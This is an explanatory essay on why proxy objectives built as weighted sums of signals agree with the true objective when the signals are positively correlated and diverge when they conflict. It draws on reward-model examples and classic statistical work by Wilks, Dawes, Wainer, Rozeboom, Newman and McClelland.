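# Why proxy objectives that agree in training diverge once correlated signals come apart

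## Signals, weights and proxy objectives

A proxy objective is a goal that people measure, teach to a machine or optimise in place of the goal they actually have. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists some familiar ones: test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Developers of AI systems also rely on proxies, because nobody can write down in full what makes one chatbot answer better than another. Many proxies add up several measurements, giving each a weight. While the measurements rise and fall together, the weights hardly affect which option ranks first, so a proxy with badly wrong weights can look faultless. Once the measurements stop moving together, the weights determine which option ranks first.

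### An example with two signals

In this example, a chatbot's answers are scored from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, z₁, and on how well they follow the user's instructions, z₂. We assume that what people want is one quarter of z₁ plus three quarters of z₂, a formula Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used in an experiment in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They chose the weights, and nothing in their work implies that real users care three times as much about instructions as about truth. Fixing the formula in advance gives a right answer to check against. We then score four answers with both this formula and a proxy that swaps the weights, using three quarters of z₁ plus one quarter of z₂.

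| Answer | Truthfulness (z₁) | Instruction-following (z₂) | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.25 |

Both formulas rank A above B, because A is better on both counts and so scores higher under any positive weights. Now suppose C and D are responses to a user who asked for a three-sentence summary of a drug leaflet. C gets every fact right but runs to two pages, while D keeps to three sentences but garbles a side effect. D's true score is one point higher than C's, but C's proxy score is one point higher than D's. C and D are a conflict pair, meaning that one option is better on one count and worse on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that when a fitted formula has the right signals but the wrong relative weights, it can misorder only conflict pairs.

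### Weights and tradeoffs

Truthfulness and instruction-following are signals, meaning measurable properties someone uses to judge an option. A signal can fail to capture what it is meant to measure. The scores in the experiment come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of rated chatbot answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 model, not human raters, graded about 256,000 answers against written criteria.

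The quarter and three quarters are weights. A weight is the amount a score rises when one signal rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The true objective is the formula people care about, and its weights are w = (¼, ¾). The proxy objective stands in for it and has weights v = (¾, ¼).

Only the ratio of the weights affects how an objective ranks answers. Multiplying both weights by ten makes the scores bigger but leaves the order unchanged. The ratio determines how much of one signal can be lost for each unit gained in the other without lowering the score. Under the true objective, a one-point gain in instruction-following makes up for a loss of up to three points of truthfulness (¾ divided by ¼), compared with up to a third of a point under the proxy.

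Every conflict pair can then be described by a ratio, the points of truthfulness lost per point of instruction-following gained. Moving from C to D loses two points of truthfulness and gains two of instruction-following, so the ratio is 1. The true objective scores such a move as an improvement when the ratio is below 3, and the proxy does so only when it is below 1/3, so they disagree about this pair. If the ratio were 4, both would score C higher, and the two objectives would agree despite the conflict between the signals. A pair can distinguish two objectives only if its ratio lies between their thresholds.

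The tradeoff between two signals depends on their units, so statisticians usually standardise the signals first. A standardised signal is the raw score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). If truthfulness averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a raw 5 becomes +2, an unusually truthful answer for that collection. Standardising can change the tradeoff that a set of weights implies. Suppose instruction-following has a standard deviation of 1. Weights of ¼ on standardised truthfulness and ¾ on standardised instruction-following then amount to ½ and ¾ on the raw points, so one raw point of instruction-following offsets 1.5 raw points of truthfulness instead of 3. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give both signals a standard deviation of 1, and with equal spreads the arithmetic in the table carries over unchanged. From here on, z₁ and z₂ are standardised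 using the averages and standard deviations of the original collection, because recomputing them on a new collection would change the tradeoffs even if the weights stayed the same.

### Correlation belongs to a collection of options

The correlation ρ between two standardised signals is the average of their product over a population of options. It ranges from −1 to +1. At −1, one signal falls exactly as the other rises; at 0, neither helps to predict the other with a straight line; at +1, they rise and fall together exactly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following across all of UltraFeedback.

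Conflict pairs become rarer as the correlation ρ between the signals rises. If the signals follow a bell curve and two answers are drawn at random from the collection, the share of conflict pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half of all pairs at zero correlation, about 28% at 0.63 and about 14% at 0.9. Real ratings are whole numbers with many ties, so these shares are rough, but the trend holds.

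The correlation matrix R contains the correlation between every pair of signals. With two signals, its only entries are ρ and a 1 for each signal's correlation with itself. UltraFeedback rates four aspects of each answer (honesty and helpfulness are the other two), so its matrix is 4×4, with six separate correlations between different aspects.

The 0.63 correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is specific to these answers. Cui and colleagues drew them from 17 models of very unequal ability, from GPT-4 down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Strong models tend to do better at most things, so mixing strong and weak models probably accounts for a good part of the correlation. The correlation could be quite different if every answer came from one strong model.

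A distribution shift is a difference between the options used to fit an objective and the options it is later applied to. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar deliberately created one. In their training sets, the two signals' differences within a pair had correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their test set contained only conflict pairs, with a correlation of −0.8. They kept the true objective's weights at ¼ and ¾ throughout, so only the mix of answers changed.

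### Where a reward model's weights come from

In the example, somebody wrote down the weights, but chatbot developers rarely do this. Their proxy is usually a reward model, which they make in three steps.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. After many thousands of such choices, developers train a second model to give every answer a single number, so that the answers people picked tend to score above the ones they passed over. The fitting uses a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person picks the first answer.

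The second model is the reward model, which takes in text and outputs a score. Its weights are implicit in how much the score changes when an answer becomes more truthful or follows the instructions more closely, so they can't be read off directly. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, the reward models were given only the texts and the choices, not z₁ or z₂, and had to learn the rest from that data.

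Developers then use the scores for training and selection. In training, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot step by step so that its answers earn higher scores. Collecting human choices and training on the scores together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to several fields, including economics and optimal control. In selection, also called best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Cui and colleagues give the example of a question about the @ symbol in the programming language Python. The single answer they sampled was wrong and scored −0.73. The best of two was partly right and scored −0.10, while the best of sixteen was correct, included a working example, and scored 0.42.

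For one version of their reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged GPT-4's ratings on the four aspects, which by default gave each aspect the same weight. On four datasets of human choices, that version picked the same answer as the human in 66.8% of pairs on average, more than the earlier open reward models in their comparison. This result doesn't show that people weigh the four aspects about equally, because a model with very unequal weights would have agreed with the equal-weight model on every pair in which one answer was better on all four aspects.

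### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

We can add a third signal to the example, the length of the answer, and assume that people do not care about length in itself. The true weights are now (¼, ¾, 0), and a proxy's weights can differ from them in three ways.

A proxy can have the right signals but the wrong weights, as (¾, ¼, 0) does. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting. Their example is a traffic controller that should limit both commute times and hard acceleration, which burns fuel, but gives acceleration too little weight. Neth describes a milder and very common version, in which nobody knows the weights, so someone just adds up the signals.

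A proxy can leave a signal out. One with weights (0, 1, 0) rewards obedience to instructions and gives no weight to truth. Pan and colleagues built a simulated epidemic in which the true objective balanced health, the economy and political cost, but one of the proxies covered only health and the economy. Such omissions often happen because some signals are easier to measure than others, which is why Neth treats them as the central case.

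A proxy can also include a signal that should not count, as (¼, ¾, ½) does by rewarding length. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the learned reward as α times the answer's true acceptability plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well aligned the reward is. The spurious feature can enter the reward unintentionally. If the better answers in a collection also happen to be longer, a model that learns to reward length will predict many of the human choices correctly.

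Actual proxies combine these errors. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, discuss a traffic system whose designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. This proxy omits one signal and includes another, since it gives commute time zero weight and puts weight on speed instead. Pan and colleagues also have a category that does not fit the scheme well. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may have the right signal and weight but still push congestion into side streets.

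All three errors are gaps between v and w, but they need different repairs. Changing the weights corrects the first, and also the third if someone has noticed the unwanted signal. It does not correct the second, because no weight can restore a quantity that nobody measured, except to the extent that another signal tracks it. It is harder to generalize about how much damage each error does. In the epidemic simulation of Pan and colleagues, giving health too little weight did not lower the true reward, but ignoring political cost did. Misweighting can also do harm, however. In their traffic simulation, too small a penalty on lane changes was harmful, although too small a penalty on acceleration was not.

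### What past agreement can establish

Whether the swapped-weights proxy counts as a bad one depends on which of two definitions in the literature is used. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference, and answers C and D show that the proxy is misspecified by that standard. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that a proxy correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, meaning the way of acting that the designer had in mind beforehand. The two rewards may diverge by any amount on behaviour that is rare or absent under that policy. The swapped weights easily meet this requirement over a collection like UltraFeedback, where truthfulness and instruction-following mostly go together.

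The weaker definition is closer to what a developer can check, and many different objectives satisfy it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) fix one proxy and one level of correlation, then consider every reward function that has that correlation with the proxy on the reference behaviour, including weighted sums of known signals with unknown weights. Any of these functions might be the true reward. The correlation requirement places no limit on the reward for behaviour that never occurs in the reference data.

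In the table, someone who picks answer A over B reveals nothing about how they trade truthfulness against instruction-following, and a thousand more choices of that kind would not either. Someone who picks D over C shows that they would give up more than one point of truthfulness for a point of instruction-following. That rules out the proxy but leaves open whether the true figure is two, three or twenty. If it is three, confirming it would take pairs in which gaining a point of instruction-following means losing slightly less than three points of truthfulness, and others in which it means losing slightly more. Two objectives may therefore agree on past cases because they have the same tradeoffs, or because those cases contained few pairs on which they could have differed.

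## Why almost any weights work when signals are positively correlated

In the running example, the true objective and the swapped-weights proxy trade off the two signals at rates that differ by a factor of nine. The correlation between the signals determines how often the two objectives rank a pair of answers differently. Statisticians and psychologists did much of the work on this between the 1930s and the 1970s, largely to learn whether it was worth estimating separate weights for test scores and grades when predicting how students or patients would fare.

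### The correlation between two weighted sums

With both signals standardised, the true score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ and the proxy score is v₁z₁ + v₂z₂. To find how closely they move together, we multiply the two scores and average the product over the population. The averages of z₁² and z₂² are both 1, and the average of z₁z₂ is ρ, so the result, called the covariance, is

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ρ(w₁v₂ + w₂v₁).

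Multiplying the true score by itself in the same way gives its variance, w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂. The correlation c between the two scores is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. For any number of signals, the formula uses the correlation matrix R:

c = w′Rv / √(w′Rw · v′Rv)

Here w′Rv is a sum over every pairing of signals i and j, including each signal with itself. Each term is the product of wᵢ, the correlation between i and j, and vⱼ.

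Multiplying all of an objective's weights by four does not change c, so in the example we can use (1, 3) and (3, 1). The covariance is then 6 + 10ρ and each variance is 10 + 6ρ, which gives

c = (3 + 5ρ) / (5 + 3ρ).

If the signals follow a bell curve, we can convert the correlation c between two objectives' scores into the share of pairs they rank differently, which is arccos(c)/π. To see why, suppose we use a scale on which the difference between two randomly drawn options is equally likely to point in any direction. We can draw the objectives on that scale as two arrows whose angle has cosine c. An objective scores the first option higher when the difference points within 90 degrees of its arrow. The objectives therefore disagree only when the difference falls in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the arrows.

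| Correlation between signals (ρ) | Correlation between scores (c) | Conflict pairs | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 40% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 14% | 7% |

At 0.63, the correlation in UltraFeedback, the two objectives would rank about 15% of pairs differently.

The disagreements at high correlations are also mostly about near-ties. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, derived the chance that two normally distributed variables rank a pair of options the same way, given the gap between the options. We can apply their formula to the proxy and true scores. If two answers' proxy scores are one standard deviation apart, the true objective reverses their order about 0.1% of the time at ρ = 0.9 and 30% of the time at ρ = 0. If the gap is only a tenth of a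 standard deviation, it reverses the order 38% of the time even at ρ = 0.9.

The same formula applies to proxies that omit a signal. A proxy that scores only truthfulness leaves out instruction-following, which has three quarters of the true weight. It misranks 40% of pairs at ρ = 0 but only 11% at ρ = 0.9, because truthful answers in the latter population nearly always follow instructions too.

### What changes with many signals

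Suppose every pair of k signals has the same positive correlation ρ. We can then split each signal into a shared part and a leftover part of its own. In a collection of answers from strong and weak chatbots, the shared part might be the general ability of the model that wrote the answer. When an objective adds up the signals, the shared parts reinforce one another, so their contribution to the variance of the score grows with k². The leftovers partly cancel, so theirs grows only with k. Changing the weights alters the mix of leftovers but only rescales the shared part. As k grows, the leftovers' share of the variance shrinks like 1/k, and the gap between c and 1 shrinks with it.

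We can extend the running example to see how fast this happens. Half the k signals now have a true weight of 1 and the other half a true weight of 3, and the proxy again swaps them. The correlation between the scores becomes

c = (4ρk + 3(1 − ρ)) / (4ρk + 5(1 − ρ)).

| Number of signals | c at ρ = 0 | Ranked differently | c at ρ = 0.6 | Ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.88 | 16% |
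| 10 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.97 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.997 | 3% |

Adding more signals does not help when they are uncorrelated, because they have no shared part. When they are correlated, the gap between c and 1 falls like 1/k, but the share of pairs ranked differently falls more slowly, like 1/√k, so making reversals ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many signals.

Samuel Wilks proved the general theorem in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). As Wainer summarises it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), virtually any combination of a large enough number of correlated predictors gives the same predictions. The predictors must correlate positively with one another, a higher value of each must always count in an option's favour, and every weight must be positive. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998)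 applies the theorem to choosing options from the top of a ranked list, on the ground that the order stays almost constant whatever the weights.

That title goes too far, because the theorem is about the correlation to expect from typical weights. If the true objective counts only one signal and the proxy counts only another, c is the correlation between those two signals, however many others there are. Adding signals can even make the worst case worse. At ρ = 0.6, an equal-weight sum of two signals correlates at 0.89 with either of them alone, but an equal-weight sum of ten correlates at only 0.80 with any one. So if people turn out to care about just one property of an answer, a longer checklist will track that property less well.

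### Random and equal weights on real data

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reported how different weights performed in five studies that he and Corrigan had brought together in 1974. In each study, people predicted an outcome from several measurements, and the researchers compared these predictions with those of weighted sums. The numbers are correlations between predictions and outcomes, called validities.

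| Outcome predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
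| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | n/a | 0.97 |

A model of a judge is a weighted sum fitted to the judge's predictions and then used in the judge's place. The optimal weights are those that best fit the outcomes in the whole sample. Cross-validated regression estimates the weights on some cases and tests them on others. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed each measurement's sign so that it would relate positively to the outcome. They then drew a number from a standard bell curve for each measurement and used its absolute value as the weight on the standardised measurement. They made 10,000 such models for each study, and the table gives their average validity. Drawing the weights from a flat distribution gave essentially the same results.

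Models of the judges predicted more accurately than the judges in every study. But random weights did about as well on average as the judges' weights, and clearly better in two of the rows, while equal weights did better every time. The judges' expertise therefore probably consisted mostly in knowing which measurements to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Psychologists had earlier taken the models' advantage as a sign that a model captures a judge's expertise and removes the inconsistency.

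Equal weights must also beat the average random model, as Dawes explains in a footnote. Averaging the predictions of the 10,000 random models gives, in effect, the equal-weight model. Because the models' errors partly cancel, their average prediction correlates better with the outcome than the individual models do on average.

The five rows are less independent than they look. The two rows about grades use the same 90 Illinois students and differ only in who judged them, so their last four figures are identical. In the ellipse study, experimenters calculated each ellipse's value with a formula that treated size, eccentricity and greyness alike, so the success of equal weights there is no evidence that they can replace unequal ones.

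We can also calculate c, the correlation between a model's weighted sum and the optimal one, by dividing the model's validity in the table by the optimal validity. This works because the optimal sum's errors are uncorrelated with every measurement, so any other weighted sum predicts the outcome only to the extent that it correlates with the optimal one. For equal weights, c is 0.74 in the neurosis study, 0.87 for the grades and 0.89 for the faculty ratings. If the scores followed a bell curve, equal and optimal weights would rank between 15% and 24% of pairs differently. These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the optimal weights also fit the noise in the sample. Even so, equal weights did well in these studies without reproducing the optimal ranking very closely.

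Dawes also reports an objection from Remus and Jenicke, who wrote in 1978 that correlations were the wrong measure because they ignore how serious each mistake is. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve picking the best from a list, which requires only the right order, and that correlations reflect order well. They do, but people can overestimate how much agreement a high correlation implies. As an example of robustness, Dawes gives the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. By the arccos formula, the two sums rank about one pair in five differently.

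### The flat maximum

Dawes calls this robustness a flat maximum, a term he takes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards. If we plot a weighted sum's performance against its weights, the curve peaks at the best weights and is nearly level around the peak. Small errors in the weights therefore reduce performance by almost nothing, and the reduction grows roughly with the square of the error.

In the running example, ρ = 0.6 and the true weights are ¼ and ¾. If we use ⅓ and ⅔ instead, the correlation with the true score is 0.997. It is 0.970 with equal weights and 0.882 with the weights swapped to ¾ and ¼. The error in each weight is twice as large with swapped weights as with equal weights, and the correlation's shortfall from 1 is about four times as large, at 0.118 compared with 0.030.

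Because of the flat maximum, equal weights tend to predict better than estimated weights when samples are small. Regression estimates the weights from data, and with few cases it partly fits chance patterns that do not recur in new cases. Wainer adds that a few extreme cases can pull the estimates far from their correct values. Equal weights avoid both problems because they are not estimated from the data, and the flat maximum means they lose little accuracy if the true weights are moderately unequal. Dawes estimated that regression needs about 15 to 20 observations per predictor to match equal weights, though the number also depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors are correlated. Strong correlation makes the weights harder to estimate as well as less important. With two signals, the sampling variance of an estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), so at ρ =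 0.9 it is about five times as large as with uncorrelated signals.

The five studies fit this account fairly well. The Illinois data had 90 students and ten measurements, or nine students per measurement, and equal weights did better than cross-validated regression, 0.60 to 0.57. The neurosis study had 861 patients and the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, or 78 patients per measurement, and regression did better, 0.46 to 0.34. The Oregon department had 111 students and three measurements, but the cross-validated weights came from only half the students. That put the ratio of students to measurements close to the break-even point, and equal weights did better, 0.48 to 0.38.

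Hogarth and Karelaia cite a larger comparison by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues over 20 datasets, which counted how often each method picked the better of two options in cases not used for fitting. Equal weights were right 69% of the time and regression 68%, but all the measurements were yes-or-no. With exact numerical values, regression rose to 76%, but Gigerenzer's group did not report the matching figure for equal weights. Hogarth and Karelaia conclude from their own formulas that regression is more likely to win when the measurements differ a lot in how well they predict the outcome and when there are many observations per measurement.

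### Wainer's theorem and its errors

Wainer went further and argued that equal weights would lose very little even if somebody knew the correct weights exactly. The supporting theorem concerns k uncorrelated predictors of an outcome, all standardised, whose correct weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer concluded that replacing every weight with 0.5 gives an expected loss below k/96 of the outcome's variance.

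The proof begins with one predictor. Using a weight a in place of the correct weight β adds (β − a)² to the variance left unexplained. An error of 0.1 therefore leaves only another 1% of the variance unexplained, which is the flat maximum again. With uncorrelated predictors the losses add up, so the average total loss is k times the average squared error for one predictor.

That average is 1/48, and the theorem's 1/96 is a mistake. Wainer integrated the squared error from −0.25 to 0.25, which gives 1/96, but didn't multiply by the probability density, which is 2 on an interval half a unit long. The same omission affects a warm-up example in the paper, where the correct weight is 0.9 and the weight used is anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The paper gives an expected loss of 0.00067 of the variance, but it should be 0.0033, five times as much.

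The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. A predictor with weight β that is uncorrelated with the others explains β² of the outcome's variance. Over the range from 0.25 to 0.75, β² averages about 0.27, so three predictors explain 81% of the variance and four would explain 108%, which is impossible. In *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (1979), the psychologist William Rozeboom proved formally that if the weights average 0.5, as the theorem assumes, there can be at most three predictors. He credited Laughlin with correcting the theorem in 1978, but judged that even the corrected version's assumptions had almost no relevance to practical prediction.

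Wainer also expected correlations between the predictors to reduce the loss. But if the errors in the weights are independent, the terms involving correlations average to zero and the expected loss stays at k/48. Positive correlations make the theorem's assumptions harder to satisfy. With three predictors, an average correlation above ⅛ pushes the expected explained variance past 100%. The theorem therefore hardly applies to large sets of positively correlated signals, the case Wilks had covered.

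Equal weights still do well where the theorem does apply. With three uncorrelated predictors, they explain about 75% of the outcome's variance, compared with 81% for the best weights. The two resulting scores correlate at about 0.96 and rank about 9% of pairs in opposite order. But this depends on the narrow range of weights, in which no predictor counts more than three times as much as another.

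A year before Wainer, Einhorn and Hogarth also found equal weights robust, but they did not recommend them when a sample was large enough to show that the true weights differed. Wainer disagreed and saw little to gain from unequal weights even with such a sample. The neurosis study supports Einhorn and Hogarth, since regression on plenty of data predicted the diagnoses much better than equal weights did.

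### When the signals form clusters

Rozeboom replaced the theorem with a more general formula. For weights assigned to the signals at random, the expected squared correlation between a weighted and an equal-weight sum of standardised signals is approximately

c² ≈ 1 / (1 + ν²(1 − α)).

The quantity ν is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so it measures how unequal they are. Its square is ¼ when half the weights are 1 and half are 3, and about 2 when a tenth of the weights are 10 and the rest are 1. The quantity α is a measure of internal consistency from test theory. It equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between signals, and it approaches 1 as more positively correlated signals are added. For large k, 1 − α is about (1 − r)/(rk), which has the same 1/k factor as the earlier argument.

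Rozeboom considers 20 signals with ν² below 0.5. The expected c² is above 0.92 if the average correlation is 0.2, and above 0.96 if it is 0.4. Weighted and equal-weight sums would then rank at most about 9% of pairs differently in the first case and about 6% in the second.

These figures are averages over random assignments of the weights, and the proxy can do much worse under a particular assignment. Suppose 20 signals form two clusters of ten, one about accuracy and the other about following instructions. Signals within a cluster correlate at 0.6 and signals from different clusters at 0.1, so all the correlations are positive, and α is a high 0.91. As before, half the signals have true weights of 1, half have true weights of 3, and the proxy swaps them. If each cluster contains five signals of each weight, the true and proxy scores correlate at 0.97 and rank 7% of pairs differently. If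 instead the true objective gives every accuracy signal a weight of 1 and every instruction signal a weight of 3, the scores correlate at only 0.69 and rank 26% of pairs differently.

The signals, their correlations and the sets of weights are the same in both cases, but in the clustered case the 20 signals act almost like two, whose correlation is only about 0.16. Counting signals is therefore a poor way to check whether the weights matter. A developer who scores answers on a dozen kinds of accuracy and a dozen kinds of obedience still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for obedience.

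Rozeboom also derived a formula for this worst case. It replaces 1 − α with λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ is the variance along the main direction in which options differ and λ₂ is the variance along the next. In the example, the main direction is overall quality and the next is the contrast between accuracy and instruction-following. The ratio λ₂/λ₁ is 0.73, while 1 − α is 0.09. The formula is exact here and gives a correlation of 0.92 between the equal-weight score and either objective. The correlation between the two objectives is 0.69 because they depart from equal weights in opposite directions.

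Rozeboom found little reason in these formulas to prefer equal weights for practical prediction, but did accept that with a fair number of moderately correlated signals, rounding reasonable weights to small whole numbers almost never makes a noticeable difference. The weights therefore only need to be in roughly the right proportions.

### One population at a time

The formula for c contains a single correlation matrix, so its value applies only to the population that matrix describes. Cross-validation does not remove this limit. The Oregon students used to test the weights came from the same department and years as those used to derive them, so the measurements were correlated in much the same way in both groups. Success on held-out cases like these is a reason to expect success on more cases from the same source. It is much weaker evidence that the weights are right, because at ρ = 0.9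 a proxy whose tradeoff is wrong by a factor of nine still produces scores that correlate at 0.97 with the true ones.

That is good enough for many purposes. Wainer recommended equal weights to people interested only in prediction, and an admissions office that sees similar applicants every year may never need to know how much a grade is worth compared with a test score. Dawes recommended them even when nobody can measure the outcome, such as how fulfilling a student's career will be. In that case, nobody can check the tradeoff against results, and the only protection is that the signals remain correlated.

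Predictors may not remain correlated even within a single department. Dawes notes that they can correlate negatively among admitted students, since an applicant with weak grades usually needed strong test scores to get in. A value of c calculated for all applicants does not apply to admitted students.

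## Why weights matter when signals are negatively correlated

When two signals are negatively correlated, as they can be among the admitted students Dawes described, an item that scores higher on one usually scores lower on the other. Most pairs are then conflict pairs, and which item ranks higher depends on the weights.

### From agreement to reversal

The formula from the running example, c = (3 + 5ρ) / (5 + 3ρ), also applies when ρ is negative, again assuming the signals follow a bell curve.

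| Correlation between signals (ρ) | Correlation between scores (c) | Conflict pairs | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 30% |
| −0.3 | 0.37 | 60% | 38% |
| −0.6 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| −0.9 | −0.65 | 86% | 73% |

With the same weights, the proxy ranks 93% of pairs correctly at ρ = 0.9, does no better than chance at ρ = −0.6, and ranks about 73% of pairs in the wrong order at ρ = −0.9. In that last case, a developer would do better to reverse the proxy's ranking.

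The reversal can be explained by rewriting both objectives using the sum of the signals, s = z₁ + z₂, and their difference, d = z₂ − z₁. With the weights multiplied by four, the true score z₁ + 3z₂ equals 2s + d, and the proxy score 3z₁ + z₂ equals 2s − d. The objectives therefore give the sum the same weight and the difference opposite weights. The variance of s is 2(1 + ρ), the variance of d is 2(1 − ρ), and the two are uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.9, the variance of s is 19 times that of d, so the opposite weights on d have little effect. At ρ = −0.9, the variance of d is 19 times that of s. At ρ = −0.6, 2s and d have equal variance, so their contributions to the covariance between the objectives cancel and the objectives are uncorrelated.

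An equal-weight score does better because it is just s, so it leaves out the difference instead of giving it the wrong sign. Any true objective with positive weights contains a positive multiple of s, so its correlation with the equal-weight score can fall towards zero but not below it. In the running example, the correlation is 0.71 at ρ = −0.6 and 0.42 at ρ = −0.9. At ρ = −1, every option has the same sum, so equal weights cannot rank the options.

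This protection can fail with three or more signals. The covariance between one standardised signal and the sum of them all is 1 plus that signal's correlations with the others. With two signals whose correlation is ρ, this is 1 + ρ, which is never negative, but with three it can be. Suppose we score answers on brevity, detail and the number of sources cited. Brevity correlates at −0.7 with each of the other two, which correlate at 0.5 with each other. The covariance between brevity and the sum is then 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4, so briefer answers tend to get lower total scores. If the true objective puts 80% of its weight on brevity and 10% on each of the others, the true and equal-weight scores correlate at −0.22 and rank 57% of pairs of answers differently. This requires unequal correlations, because if every pair of signals has the same correlation, the sum cannot have a negative covariance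 with any signal, however many there are.

### Choosing the best of 24 cars

The attributes of real options usually have a mixture of positive and negative correlations. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, tested the effect of weights on such a mixture, using data from the Automobile Club of Southern California. The club had scored 24 cars on 11 attributes, which it chose with help from engineers and its members. It weighted the attributes from 20 points for fuel economy down to 3 for a small turning circle, out of a total of 88. Although every scale ran from 0 to 1 with higher values better, acceleration, quietness and crashworthiness all correlated negatively with fuel economy.

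Newman rescored the cars with three other sets of weights: equal weights, the attributes' ranks (from 11 for the most important to 1 for the least), and the club's weights multiplied by those ranks, which made them very uneven. The Volvo 164E came first under the club's weights and both sets based on ranks. The BMW 530i came first under equal weights, but it tied for eighth under the club's weights and came fourteenth under the multiplied weights.

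Newman's full table has only two winners, so his summary overstates the result when it says that three weighting schemes led to different cars being "best". But when he split the cars into three price classes, at least one set of weights changed the winner in every class. Any two of the four rankings put about 8% to 21% of pairs of cars in opposite order, so the winner can change even when the rankings mostly agree.

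Newman acknowledged that the experiment was limited, since he had no theoretical reason for his alternative weights and picked them because they were different. He also wrote that no theory existed for negatively correlated attributes, so each case would need its own test.

### Negative correlation on the Pareto frontier

Two years later, McClelland's *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978) supplied much of that theory. He accepted the mathematics behind equal weights but argued that it applied to prediction, whereas decision makers have to choose. An admissions committee needs no formula to prefer an applicant with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5. It has trouble with applicants who have high scores and low grades, or the reverse, and it needs weights to choose among them. Most of the positive correlation between scores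 and grades comes from the easy comparisons.

McClelland gave two reasons to expect negative correlations, both taken from earlier work by Newman, Seaver and Edwards. First, people often have to give up one good thing to get another, as when a cheaper commute takes longer. Second, a sensible person ignores dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. Among the remaining options, which form the Pareto frontier, the signals can be negatively correlated even if they correlate positively in the population.

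If we list the frontier options for two signals from the lowest z₁ to the highest, z₂ must fall at every step, because otherwise one option would dominate the one before it. Every pair on the frontier is therefore a conflict pair, and the rank correlation between the two signals is exactly −1. The Pearson correlation can be weaker, depending on the frontier's shape and how the options are spaced along it.

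Newman's cars are an example, with the club's total score as one signal and low price as the other. Across all 24 cars, the correlation is −0.66. Sixteen of the cars are each dominated by another that is at least as good and costs less. Among the other eight, McClelland found a correlation of −0.87.

To get typical values, McClelland put both signals on a scale from 0 to 1 and used the family of curves x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1 as model frontiers. The exponent a sets how severe the tradeoff is. At a = 1, the frontier is a straight line, and each gain on one signal means an equal loss on the other. At a = 2, it is a quarter-circle. At a = 8, it is nearly a square corner, where one option scores about 0.92 on both signals. He thought most practical problems would fall between 1 and 8. Below 1, the curve bends inwards, and any weighted sum is highest at one of its two ends. Above 8, some option is so close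 to perfect on both signals that the choice is obvious.

The correlation is −1 on the straight line. McClelland simulated 5,000 random options along each of the other curves and found correlations of −0.93 for a = 2, −0.86 for a = 3 and −0.73 for a = 8. He also derived 9π/4 − 8, or about −0.931, as the exact value for the quarter circle (a = 2), but he mistakenly spread the squares of x₁ evenly instead of spreading the options evenly along the arc. Even spacing along the arc gives −0.918, a difference too small to affect his argument.

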